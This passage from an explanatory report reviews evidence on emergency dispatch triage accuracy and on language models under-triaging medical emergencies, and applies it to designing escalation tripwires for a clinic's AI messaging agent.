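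The dispatcher therefore applies an "any" rule to the two answers when deciding whether to send an ambulance, and an "all" rule when deciding whether to start compressions. The "any" rule also suits patients in shock or respiratory failure, who need an ambulance just as fast. Compressions can hurt someone whose heart is still beating, which justifies the stricter "all" rule, although the harm is small. The American Heart Association cites research in which about 1 in 50 adults who received compressions by mistake suffered an injury, always to the chest wall.

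The word "normally" is there because many people gasp after their heart stops. These slow, laboured breaths, called agonal breathing, don't keep anyone alive, but a caller who is asked "Is he breathing?" may see the chest move and truthfully answer yes. *Diagnosis of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest by Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Drennan, Geri and colleagues, 2020) found that studies consistently report gasping as one of the biggest barriers to recognising cardiac arrest. At one dispatch centre it describes, training and feedback cut the share of calls with misinterpreted gasping from 25% to 10%, and recognition of cardiac arrest rose from 89% to 95%.

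The word "normally" doesn't fully solve the problem, because an untrained caller has to judge what normal breathing is. *Optimization of Dispatcher Assisted (DA)-recognition of OHCA* (Malta Hansen, Juul Grabmayr and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 60 papers for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, which reviews the evidence behind resuscitation guidelines. It found that establishing whether the patient was breathing normally was still the main difficulty. Some services had tried leaving breathing out of the first assessment, or asking the caller to put a hand on the patient's stomach, but no alternative did better than the two questions. This is limited support for the two questions, because no randomised trial had compared two protocols; the one trial in the review tested a machine alert.

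Until 2025, European guidance told bystanders to check both consciousness and breathing before calling. The European Resuscitation Council's *ERC BLS Guideline 2025* (2025) tells them to call as soon as they find someone unconscious and then assess breathing, which is harder to judge, with the dispatcher's help if they are unsure. An agent designer could copy this by having the agent hand over on a cue that is easy to judge and leave the cue that takes expertise to the human, though this would mean more handovers.

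### How often call-takers recognise an arrest

Drennan and colleagues reviewed 47 studies covering about 927,000 patients. The studies differed too much to pool, so the review reports medians. Median sensitivity was 79% (range 46% to 98%). Specificity could be calculated for only 12 studies of the general population, with a median of 99% (range 32% to 100%). The median likelihood ratio for a recognised arrest was 55, far higher than the ratio for almost any back pain flag.

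That 99% specificity needs a caveat, because some studies counted every other emergency call as a correct negative, including the many that nobody would mistake for a cardiac arrest. Specificity was much lower where researchers counted only unconscious patients. The extreme case is a Canadian study of calls about suspected cardiac arrest, for which Bohm and Kurland list a sensitivity of 65.9% and a specificity of 32.3%. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.659/0.677, or 0.97, so the dispatchers' verdict carried almost no information among those calls. A clinic testing how well its agent recognises heart attacks should measure specificity on messages about chest, arm and jaw complaints, and leave out requests to move an appointment.

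In the one study of children, call-takers recognised 71% of cardiac arrests with a specificity of 96%. But the base rate was so low (122 arrests among 53,211 children) that about 24 of every 25 calls they flagged as arrests were false alarms.

The American Heart Association's target is for dispatchers to recognise 75% of all confirmed cardiac arrests. The median time from the start of the call should be under 90 seconds to recognition and under 150 seconds to the first compression. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* reports recognition in 79% of 936 arrests. The association also has a second measure, which leaves out arrests nobody could have recognised by phone. A service could improve its score on the second measure by declaring difficult calls unrecognisable, but not on the first, which counts every confirmed arrest. Anyone who lets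 a vendor exclude "unforeseeable" cases from an agent's sensitivity should also ask for the figure that includes them.

The latest international statement, *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science* (Bray, Smyth and colleagues, 2025), keeps a strong recommendation from 2020 that dispatch centres use a standard algorithm or standard criteria, though the evidence for this is of very low certainty. It also keeps a suggestion that centres look for ways to miss fewer arrests. The statement doesn't favour scripts over criteria. In the only direct comparison that Drennan and colleagues found, call-takers recognised 82% of arrests with the scripted MPDS and 77% with a criteria-based protocol, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

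### Accuracy on other calls

Most emergencies have no equivalent of the two questions. Bohm and Kurland reviewed 18 studies of dispatch accuracy and rated the quality of evidence as very low in 13, low in four and moderate in one. Sensitivity ranged from 66% to 93% for cardiac arrest and from 53% to 86% for stroke. Stroke is harder to identify partly because callers describe it in many ways. In one of the studies, more than a tenth of stroke patients were classified as "sick person" and about another tenth as falls.

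Comparisons of stroke protocols can also mislead. The scripted stroke tool in the MPDS had a sensitivity of 86.4% and a specificity of 26.6%, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Criteria-based dispatchers in Vaud had 67.8% and 98.6%, for a ratio of about 48. But the MPDS figures come from calls that dispatchers had already identified as possible strokes, while Vaud's predictive values imply a base rate of around 0.2%, so its figures must cover emergency calls of nearly every kind. Most of the gap probably comes from the same denominator problem as in cardiac arrest, not from the Vaud dispatchers' use of judgement.

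The best overall measurement comes from Geneva, where nurses and paramedics answer the calls. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* (Larribau, Chappuis and colleagues, 2020) describes their procedure. The dispatcher establishes what happened and where, checks consciousness and then breathing, picks one of 53 symptoms, and assigns one of five levels of urgency. Eleven symptoms have a written protocol, which the dispatcher reads from the most serious item down. For the other 42, the dispatcher relies on knowledge of the triage scale.

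Larribau and colleagues compared 148,979 of these assessments with the severity score that the ambulance crew later gave. Of the patients, 21% were severe. The decision to use lights and sirens had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 47.3%, which gives

$$LR_{+} = \frac{0.875}{1 - 0.473} = 1.66 \qquad LR_{-} = \frac{1 - 0.875}{0.473} = 0.26$$

Before the dispatch decision, a patient's chance of having a severe condition was 21% (odds of 0.266). Among patients who got lights and sirens, it was 30.6% (odds of 0.441), which is the positive predictive value. Among those who didn't, it was 6.6% (odds of 0.070). About 60% of patients got lights and sirens, and their chance of a severe condition was only about ten percentage points above average. The system is better at identifying patients who can wait than patients with severe conditions.

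Larribau and colleagues set their results beside those from Vaud and from Perth in Western Australia, and Nicoletta and colleagues give comparable figures for standard MPDS priorities in Quebec:

| Service | Protocol | Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Symptom list and judgement | 87.5% | 47.3% | 21% | 1.7 | 30.6% |
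| Vaud | Criteria-based | 86% | 48% | 14% | 1.7 | 21.7% |
| Perth | MPDS | 93.3% | 48.7% | 3.3% | 1.8 | 5.9% |
| Quebec | MPDS | 90% | 32.6% | 20% | 1.3 | 25.3% |

The positive predictive values differ fivefold, mostly because the base rates differ. The likelihood ratios are similar, with no clear divide between the scripted services and the others. Only the two Swiss services defined a severe case the same way, so small differences in the table mean little. In Geneva, sensitivity was higher for symptoms with written protocols and specificity was higher for those without, but severe cases were also twice as common among the symptoms with protocols, so these data don't show whether the protocols made the difference.

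### Merging two levels of urgency

Torlén and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two protocols, the Medical Index and RETTS-A, with actors as the callers. RETTS-A is a prototype based on the triage scale used in most Swedish emergency departments. The call-taker grades the patient's vital signs, picks one or two of 32 symptom charts, and gives the call the most urgent colour that any of these produces (red, orange, yellow or green). Fifty-three call-takers handled 1,293 simulated calls, about half with each protocol. Eight experts had agreed in advance on the right priority for each scenario.

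| | Medical Index, three levels | RETTS-A, four levels | RETTS-A, red and orange merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct priority | 55% | 48% | 66% |
| Sensitivity for the top level | 82.6% | 54.0% | 78.9% |
| Specificity for the top level | 59.0% | 83.6% | 48.0% |

The last two columns describe the same calls. In 114 of them, the call-taker and the experts had disagreed only about whether the call was red or orange, so merging the two levels made all 114 count as correct. This moved RETTS-A from seven points behind the Medical Index to eleven points ahead, although no call-taker's decision had changed.

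Neither version is a fair comparison. Random guessing would be right a third of the time with three levels and a quarter of the time with four. The call-takers, who had a median of seven years at the service, had trained on the Medical Index, but for RETTS-A they got some reading material and a 30-minute meeting. The under-triage is still worrying, because call-takers set the priority too low in 23.4% of calls with RETTS-A, compared with 6.3% with the Medical Index.

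A similar dispute followed the Quebec study. Nicoletta and colleagues counted MPDS levels C, D and E as urgent, along with Quebec's own level P3, which covers urgent but stable cases. Crews found 86% of the P3 patients stable. Leaving P3 out raised the accuracy of Quebec's priorities from 39.1% to 54.5%. Scott and colleagues, who maintain the MPDS and so have a stake in the result, object that level C calls often don't require lights and sirens, as with the man whose only symptom is chest pain, so it is a mistake to count his call as a false alarm.

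That objection is fair. They also argue that a patient who turns out to be stable may still have needed the check. This is harder to accept without limits, because no result could then show that a protocol sends too many ambulances. A Swedish study, *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, makes the narrower point that the caller may leave something out and the patient's condition may change before the crew arrives. A reviewer of an agent's decisions can score each case twice, once on what the message contained and once on what happened to the patient. If a case fails only the second test, the rule handled the available facts correctly and the agent needs a better question.

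### When a hunch may override the rules

The London Ambulance Service let call-takers raise a call's MPDS code when they felt the case was worse than the code indicated. If these hunches were good, patients whose calls were raised from C to D should have been sicker than those whose calls stayed at C, but a year of records showed no difference. The odds that the crew rushed the patient to hospital were 0.89 times as high after an override (interval 0.34 to 2.33), and the odds ratio for cardiac arrest was 0 (interval up to 41). Results were similar for overrides to level E.

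The researchers took this as support for scripts over individual judgement, but the data are too thin for that. They are compatible with the odds of a serious case being more than twice as high when there was a hunch, and also with the odds being two thirds lower. Nobody in London could demonstrate a benefit from hunches, which is a reason to test them before relying on them.

Dispatchers can also suspect that a call is less serious than the protocol indicates. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, several dispatchers said that following their protocol to the letter sends out ambulances they consider unnecessary, and that they follow it partly to protect themselves against complaints. They may well be right about many of those calls, but interviews can't show how often. Malta Hansen and colleagues list when to leave the script as a question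 for further study.

Some protocols have a built-in safeguard that lets a second assessment raise the urgency set by the first. RETTS-A uses the most urgent of its results. In the English service described in *The new Red 1 ambulance response time definition*, the call-taker first picks a quick category, and the full triage overrides it if it reveals a more serious problem.

This evidence suggests that an agent's judgement should be able to add a handover but never cancel one. The agent can hand over a message that matches no cue but seems wrong, with a sentence explaining why, but it must hand over any message that matches a cue, even if the patient sounds relaxed. An unnecessary handover takes some staff time, whereas a missed one can lead to a patient's death. If the model can argue itself out of the rule, other people may also be able to talk it out of the rule.

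Staff should count these extra handovers separately and compare their success rate with the share of urgent messages among those the agent kept. The clinic's agent kept 17,840 messages, of which 20, or about 0.11%, were urgent. If one in a hundred of its hunches turned out to be urgent, that rate would be far below the ordinary tripwire's 8.3%, but it would mean a likelihood ratio of 9 among messages that had matched no cue. Catching ten of the 20 missed patients this way would take about 1,000 extra handovers, which the clinic may or may not find worthwhile. The clinic would also need several hundred hunches to find out how good they are. At that rate, 500 hunches would include about five urgent messages, whereas 500 kept messages picked at random would include 0.56 on average.

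### Wording rules for agents

A tripwire question should be about something a person can observe. The designers of RETTS-A dropped circulation and body temperature from its vital signs because a call-taker can't judge them without examining the patient. Labels for a whole situation make poor cues. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* reports a specificity of 11%, and transport accidents accounted for most of the needlessly high priorities. In Geneva, 89% of the lights-and-siren responses to trauma and accidents went to patients whose condition wasn't severe. Larribau and colleagues criticise keywords such as "traffic accident" for covering very different patients. These findings are evidence against vague categories, but none of them compares two wordings of one question, so the advice on wording is an inference. For the clinic, that advice means replacing "Is this message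 urgent?" with "Does the patient mention pain, pressure or heaviness in the chest, arm or jaw?", which would catch a patient whose arm feels heavy.

The decisive question should come first, and the evidence for this is more direct, though observational. The review *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* describes research in which call-takers recognised cardiac arrests later when they pursued the caller's main complaint before asking about consciousness and breathing. It also links missed arrests to calls in which nobody asked about breathing. NHS Pathways, the other triage system in British ambulance services, starts with questions about life-threatening problems, according to RCEMLearning's *Emergency Operations Centre*. The order probably matters less when an agent reads a finished message, because it has all the text at once. It matters a great deal when the agent has to write back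 and wait, since a patient may answer only the first question. The same is true when the agent acts in steps, since a check made after a payment cannot prevent it.

A tripwire question should have a defined response for when the answer is unknown. In the Copenhagen area, "unclear problem" was the most common reason for an emergency call, at 19%. *Emergency call utilization over a 10-years period* cites one study in which patients in the second-highest urgency level were more likely to die if their problem was unclear than if it was known, and another in which "unclear problem" was among the three deadliest categories. So a missing answer can itself be a warning sign. How an agent should handle one is a matter of inference. If the model can answer only yes or no, it has to guess when the message doesn't contain the answer, and a guessed "no" looks the same in the log as a real one. With "not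 stated" as a third answer, the designer can have the agent ask once more, and hand over if no reply comes within an hour or before the next irreversible step. The designer should also track how often the model answers "not stated", because Danish dispatchers used "unclear problem" much less after a period of attention to its use.

The case for few urgency levels is the weakest of these. The Swedish simulation shows that people often confuse neighbouring levels and that merging them improves the score, but not that patients do better. Scott and colleagues recommend the opposite for Quebec, with more than five types of response. A workable compromise is to record detailed reasons but have only one urgency level for each action staff can take. Geneva does something similar by reducing five triage levels to three ambulance priorities. If the clinic's staff can phone a patient now, phone the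 same day or leave the message to the agent, three levels are enough, because a fourth would add a boundary for the model to get wrong without changing what staff do.

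## Why cues are missed

A tripwire with well-chosen cues and careful questions can still miss urgent patients, like the 20 a month at the clinic. The patient may never mention the cue, or may describe it in words that the agent doesn't connect with it. The agent may give more weight to a reassuring fact in the same message. Or it may notice the danger, even comment on it, and still keep the message instead of escalating it. These failures need different fixes, since a follow-up question helps when the patient left something out but not when the agent already had the fact and didn't act on it.

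Most of the evidence on how language models miss cues dates from 2026 and relies on vignettes, short written cases for which doctors have agreed on the right answer.

### The patient never mentions the cue

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what level of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

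When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on the level of care, and worse on the condition.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out information that the model needed. Users added symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. So in at least nine of the 30 conversations the model never had enough information, and a tripwire could not have fired on the symptoms that users left out.

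Missing facts explain only part of the drop. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many users then left it out of their answers. The clinic's agent avoids this loss because its handover goes to a clinician and doesn't depend on a patient picking the right suggestion out of a reply. It can still miss facts the patient hasn't mentioned, so it has to ask for them. All three models are well behind today's, and a newer one may ask better questions.

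### The patient describes the cue in other words

The classic medical example of a missed cue is gasping in cardiac arrest, which callers often report as breathing. Something similar seems to happen when patients write to a language model. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* tested 24 red-flag cases. The responses under-triaged 10 of them when the prompt was written from a patient's point of view, 6 from a general physician's, and 3 from a specialist's. The difference between patient and specialist is barely statistically significant (odds ratio 5.0, interval 1.17 to 21.46), and the difference between patient and general physician could easily be chance.

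Sometimes a model misses a cue because it focuses on something else the patient said. In two of the conversations Bean and colleagues read, the model expanded on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that wasn't central to the case. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports a broader version of this in triage cases that unfold step by step, where models keep focusing on the main complaint and fail to use later information. Call-takers make much the same mistake when they pursue the caller's main complaint before asking about breathing.

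Some misses aren't caused by the wording of the message. Two of Bean and colleagues' participants sent very similar messages about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three models the same 150 respiratory questions twice, in separate conversations. The two answers differed enough to change what a patient might do in 6% of pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 11% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 15% for Grok 4.1. A clinic therefore can't conclude that it has fixed a miss just because the agent catches the same message on a rerun.

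### Reassuring facts outweigh the cue

The best-known example is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, including how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version had only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. Each of the 60 vignettes then ran under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a relative or friend played the symptoms down, and whether something such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. That gave 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency from clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one level, with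 these results:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

The 51.6% drew most of the attention, but it rests on just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). The journal's published *Peer Review File* shows that a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, and the researchers then tested four textbook ones:

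| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

Over all six scenarios the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. A different choice of scenarios could have moved that rate a long way in either direction, so it is no better as an estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies. The 16 conditions also add little information. The same reviewer pointed out that they hardly changed the answers, so the 960 tests weren't really separate.

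The asthma case shows how a reassuring sign can outweigh a warning sign. The patient had wheezed for 12 hours and used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which in this setting points to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then noted that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences" and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

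With ketoacidosis, the extra findings may have done harm. All 16 responses to the symptoms-only version recommended the emergency department. Five of the 16 responses to the version with results didn't, citing findings such as stable vital signs, normal potassium or normal kidney function.

These facts are true but weak evidence. For example, someone in the early stages of a dangerous asthma attack can often still talk. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the tool recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger is in how the illness will progress. That conclusion fits both scenarios, but two are too few to support it strongly.

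Removing reassuring facts altogether would be a mistake. Including test results raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly because the tool sent fewer people with minor problems to a doctor. Among patients who could safely stay at home, over-triage fell from 95.3% to 34.4%.

The opinion of a relative or friend also affected the recommendation, but only in the borderline vignettes, for which the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The recommendation shifted from its baseline in 8 of 240 responses without such an opinion, and in 32 of 240 when a relative or friend played the symptoms down. These raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published odds ratio is higher, at 11.7 (interval 3.7 to 36.6), because it comes from a model that compares responses within each vignette.

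The direction of the effect is much less clear, since 21 of the 40 shifts went towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a relative's opinion, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In clear cases that needed care immediately or within 48 hours, under-triage was if anything rarer with the opinion (15 of 112 responses) than without it (20 of 112). So a bystander's view can change a borderline decision, but the study doesn't show that it reliably shifts the decision towards less urgent care. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, although the data are compatible with under-triage being up to 14 percentage points more common for Black patients.

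### A crisis banner that came and went

ChatGPT Health also has something close to a tripwire. When a user seems to be at risk of suicide, it should show a banner below the answer headed "Help is available", with a link to the American 988 crisis line.

One scenario described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts who had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results. The recommended level of care was the same in all 32 responses. Normal laboratory results presumably have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for suicide risk, so they shouldn't have changed anything.

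A reviewer asked for more cases, and the researchers added five scenarios on 27 January. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the results for all seven:

| Scenario | Suicidal thoughts | Method in mind | Banner, with test results | Banner, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 27-year-old | Active | Yes | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | Active | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
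| First-ever thoughts, under acute stress | Active | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| After job loss | Active | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| After an antidepressant failed | Active | No | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| While drinking | Active | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Worsening depression | Passive | No | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses (18%) and never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes. Test results can't be the whole explanation, because in the antidepressant scenario the banner appeared more often when test results were included than when they were left out.

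Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' institution, quotes a senior author's view that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The table only weakly supports this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses where the patient had a method in mind and in 23 of 96 where the patient had active thoughts but no method, and in each group every banner came from a single scenario. The article and its supplement are also inconsistent about whether the drinking scenario involved a method. In their reply to the reviewer, the researchers wrote that they had found no systematic relationship with severity or with test results. The alerts can fairly be called unpredictable, which is a serious flaw in a safeguard.

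Crisis handling was still patchy in a later test of other systems. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese model Doubao in 4. A complete response is a stricter standard than a banner, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### How much the answer format matters

OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for GPs, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it continuously updates the model. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) made a similar objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* and backed it with experiments. Few patients write prompts like the original one, which told the tool to rely only on the message, answer with one letter from A to D, and choose a letter even if it would normally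 ask a question first.

They gave five models the same asthma case 25 times with a forced letter and 25 times with a free-text answer, and counted how often each model recommended emergency care:

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
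| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models that always recommended emergency care when they answered in their own words scored between 0% and 24% when they had to choose a lettered option. The effect was much smaller in a wider test of 17 scenarios, where patient-style messages and free-text answers raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%.

The reply has serious limits, most of which Fraile Navarro and colleagues list. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they tested general models. According to the original study's log, the product ran on GPT-5-mini. Language models wrote the 17 scenarios, and only a minority closely match the original cases. Each test was a single message, so it didn't measure what a real conversation would add. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the free-text answers, and both were also among the five models tested.

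In their check with the original study's own prompts, GPT-5.2, which had failed most of the forced-letter trials above, recommended emergency care in all 32 responses. Claude Opus 4.6, which had passed every forced-letter trial, recommended it in only 7 of 16 asthma responses and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis responses. It did especially poorly when someone played the symptoms down. Removing the exam-style instructions helped some models and hurt others. Forcing a letter answer can evidently cause a model to miss an emergency, but whether it does depends on the model and the case.

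After the reply, 51.6% is no longer a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. The banner results still hold, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test the banner. The effect of a relative's opinion in borderline cases also holds, at least within the exam format, since the format was the same with and without the opinion. The explanations remain a problem too, because ChatGPT Health wrote in its own words that the asthma attack didn't appear immediately life-threatening.

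The format effect also matters for agent designers, not just for exams. An agent usually has to turn its reading of a message into a code such as "urgent" or "routine" before other software can act on it, which resembles the forced-letter condition.

### The agent notices the danger but keeps the case

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examined models' internal features to find the source of the format effect. Features linked to medical content were most active on the patient's story whichever format the answer took, and most of the differences behind the effect were between neighbouring levels of urgency. This suggests that the models process the case in much the same way each time and that the problem arises later, when they convert the result into a label. The Swedish call-takers who confused red with orange had a similar problem.

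The gap can also appear without a forced choice. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier that read the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The model's own free-text answers flagged only 45.1% of the dangers. The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the first figure measures ranking and the second measures sensitivity, so the size of the gap means little. It is harder to dispute that the model held information it didn't use.

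Larger models do this less often. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested cancer treatment decisions and found that models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but left it out of their final decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it committed to an action more readily, but often the wrong one.

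The most extreme case is an audit of gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave the model symptom descriptions in Japanese and had it choose one of ten actions, from resting to calling an ambulance, and state the timing in a separate field. In the six red-flag scenarios, the action fell below the acceptable minimum in 99.7% to 100% of responses under every setting. For a sudden severe headache, the most common action was self-care. Many of the red-flag responses combined an inadequate action with immediate timing.

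Harada's prompts told the model to behave like a layperson and to avoid diagnosis and treatment advice. This may explain much of the result, and the rate is not a reliable guide to current models. The form of the failure is still useful to a designer, because a tripwire that checked only the action field would have missed nearly every emergency, while one that also fired on "immediately" in the timing field would have caught many of them. Harada also reduced the randomness of the output, which raised agreement between repeated runs on red-flag cases from about 0.45 to above 0.9 but did not make the answers safer.

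Checking for low confidence wouldn't catch these cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time. In the ChatGPT Health study, stated confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette.

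### How often newer models miss emergencies

Xiao and colleagues ran their respiratory test in July 2026 with free-text answers and no exam instructions, so the forced-letter effect can't account for the models' misses. Of 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11 (22%). In many cases the models also failed to mention the danger, naming all the essential warning signs in only 44, 39 and 34 of the 50 responses, respectively.

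The true shortfall may be larger. Only 42, 36 and 31 of the high-risk responses gave an acceptable recommendation, so between 8 and 19 didn't. Some of these presumably gave no clear recommendation, but the published count of such answers is too small to explain the difference.

In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the medical search tool OpenEvidence in September 2026 on 20 invented cases of women having cancer treatment. All three identified all 12 urgent cases, and most of their errors on the other eight were overly cautious.

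With only 12 cases, a model that misses one emergency in five would still catch them all about 7% of the time. The researchers built the cases from the headings of a telephone triage tool, so the cues came in the expected words. They also asked "Can this patient stay at home?", which is nearly a tripwire question, whereas Xiao and colleagues asked the models only to answer the patient's question clearly and concisely. The two studies' cases differ too much to attribute the better result to the narrower question, but it plausibly contributed and is easy to copy.

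Other results are more reassuring. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, models with an ordinary prompt identified both emergency cases every time, and 88% of errors across all prompts were over-triage. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models, which generally recognised emergencies. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review of dedicated triage tools, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and none of the studies it reviewed attributed serious harm to a tool.

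Miss rates ranged from zero to more than a fifth, so a vendor's quoted rate applies only to the combination of model, prompt and cases that produced it. A clinic that changes any of these needs a new figure.

### Repairs for each kind of miss

The first fix is to keep the tripwire separate from the general reply. The scripted design makes this easy because code decides whether to escalate, based on the model's answers. The clinic's agent copies out the sentence that supports each answer, and it drafts its reply to the patient only after the code has decided, so a soothing paragraph about speaking in full sentences can't affect the decision.

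Separating the check from the model's answer isn't enough. The crisis banner was already separate, yet it stopped appearing when the message also included normal blood tests. The study doesn't show what triggers the banner, but irrelevant detail could divert a check that weighs the whole message at once, just as it can divert the main answer. A stricter design would have a second call judge only the copied sentence, without the laboratory results or the relative's opinion. That call would lose context that sometimes matters, such as whether the patient is quoting someone else's symptoms, so the clinic would have to measure how many needless handovers it causes.

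The second repair is to prevent reassuring facts, or the agent's own judgement, from cancelling a decisive cue. Subtracting points for normal results in a weighted score is reasonable for middling cues. But for a few cues, such as suicidal thoughts with a method in mind or an asthma attack that persists after repeated use of a rescue inhaler, the agent should escalate regardless of what else the message contains. The inhaler cue also covers emergencies that depend on how an illness is progressing, because it is based on whether treatment has worked and can apply before the patient looks ill.

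The payments agent needs the same rule. Suppose an invoice has a new bank account, but the amount matches the purchase order and the supplier has been reliable for ten years. Both facts could easily also be true of a diverted payment, so neither should cancel the stop.

This rule can cause false alarms. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* describes an app that treats any "yes" to a high-urgency question as urgent. The app rarely missed urgent patients, but its specificity was low, partly because it fed patients' own pain ratings directly into the priority. The list of decisive cues therefore has to stay short, and a cue as common and subjective as severe pain probably doesn't belong on it.

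The third repair is to ask for missing facts. In Bean and colleagues' study, seven of the 16 people whose first message to a model was incomplete added symptoms later, so some patients will supply what's missing if the conversation continues. A "not stated" answer can show an agent when to ask, but neither the forced-letter prompt nor Harada's form allowed one.

Unfamiliar wording is harder to design for. The clinic can collect the phrases patients used in messages the agent missed and add them to the question as examples, but this will mainly help with those same phrases.

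To choose the right repair, the clinic needs to know why the agent missed a cue. For every message, the log should record the agent's answer to each cue question, the sentence it relied on, and the final decision. If the cue isn't in the message, the agent should have asked about it. If the cue is there but the agent answered "no" or "not stated", the wording or a competing detail got in the way, and rerunning the message several times without the reassuring facts will help show which. If the agent answered "yes" but kept the message instead of escalating it, the fault is in the step from answer to action, and rewording the question won't fix it.

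## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of over-triage

Some of the clinic's 20 monthly misses may come from the threshold rather than from misread messages. Suppose a message is urgent, but the agent estimates the chance of that at 2% and doesn't escalate it because its threshold is 5%. A threshold below 2% would have caught that patient. It would also have sent staff many messages they didn't need to see, so the clinic has to decide how many of those it will open to avoid one miss.

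### The break-even probability

Let $c$ be the cost of one handover, $M$ the cost of one miss, and $p$ the probability that the target event is present. Handing over costs $c$ whatever the case turns out to be. Keeping the case costs nothing if it is harmless and $M$ if it isn't, which averages out at $pM$. So the agent should hand over when $pM$ exceeds $c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{M}$$

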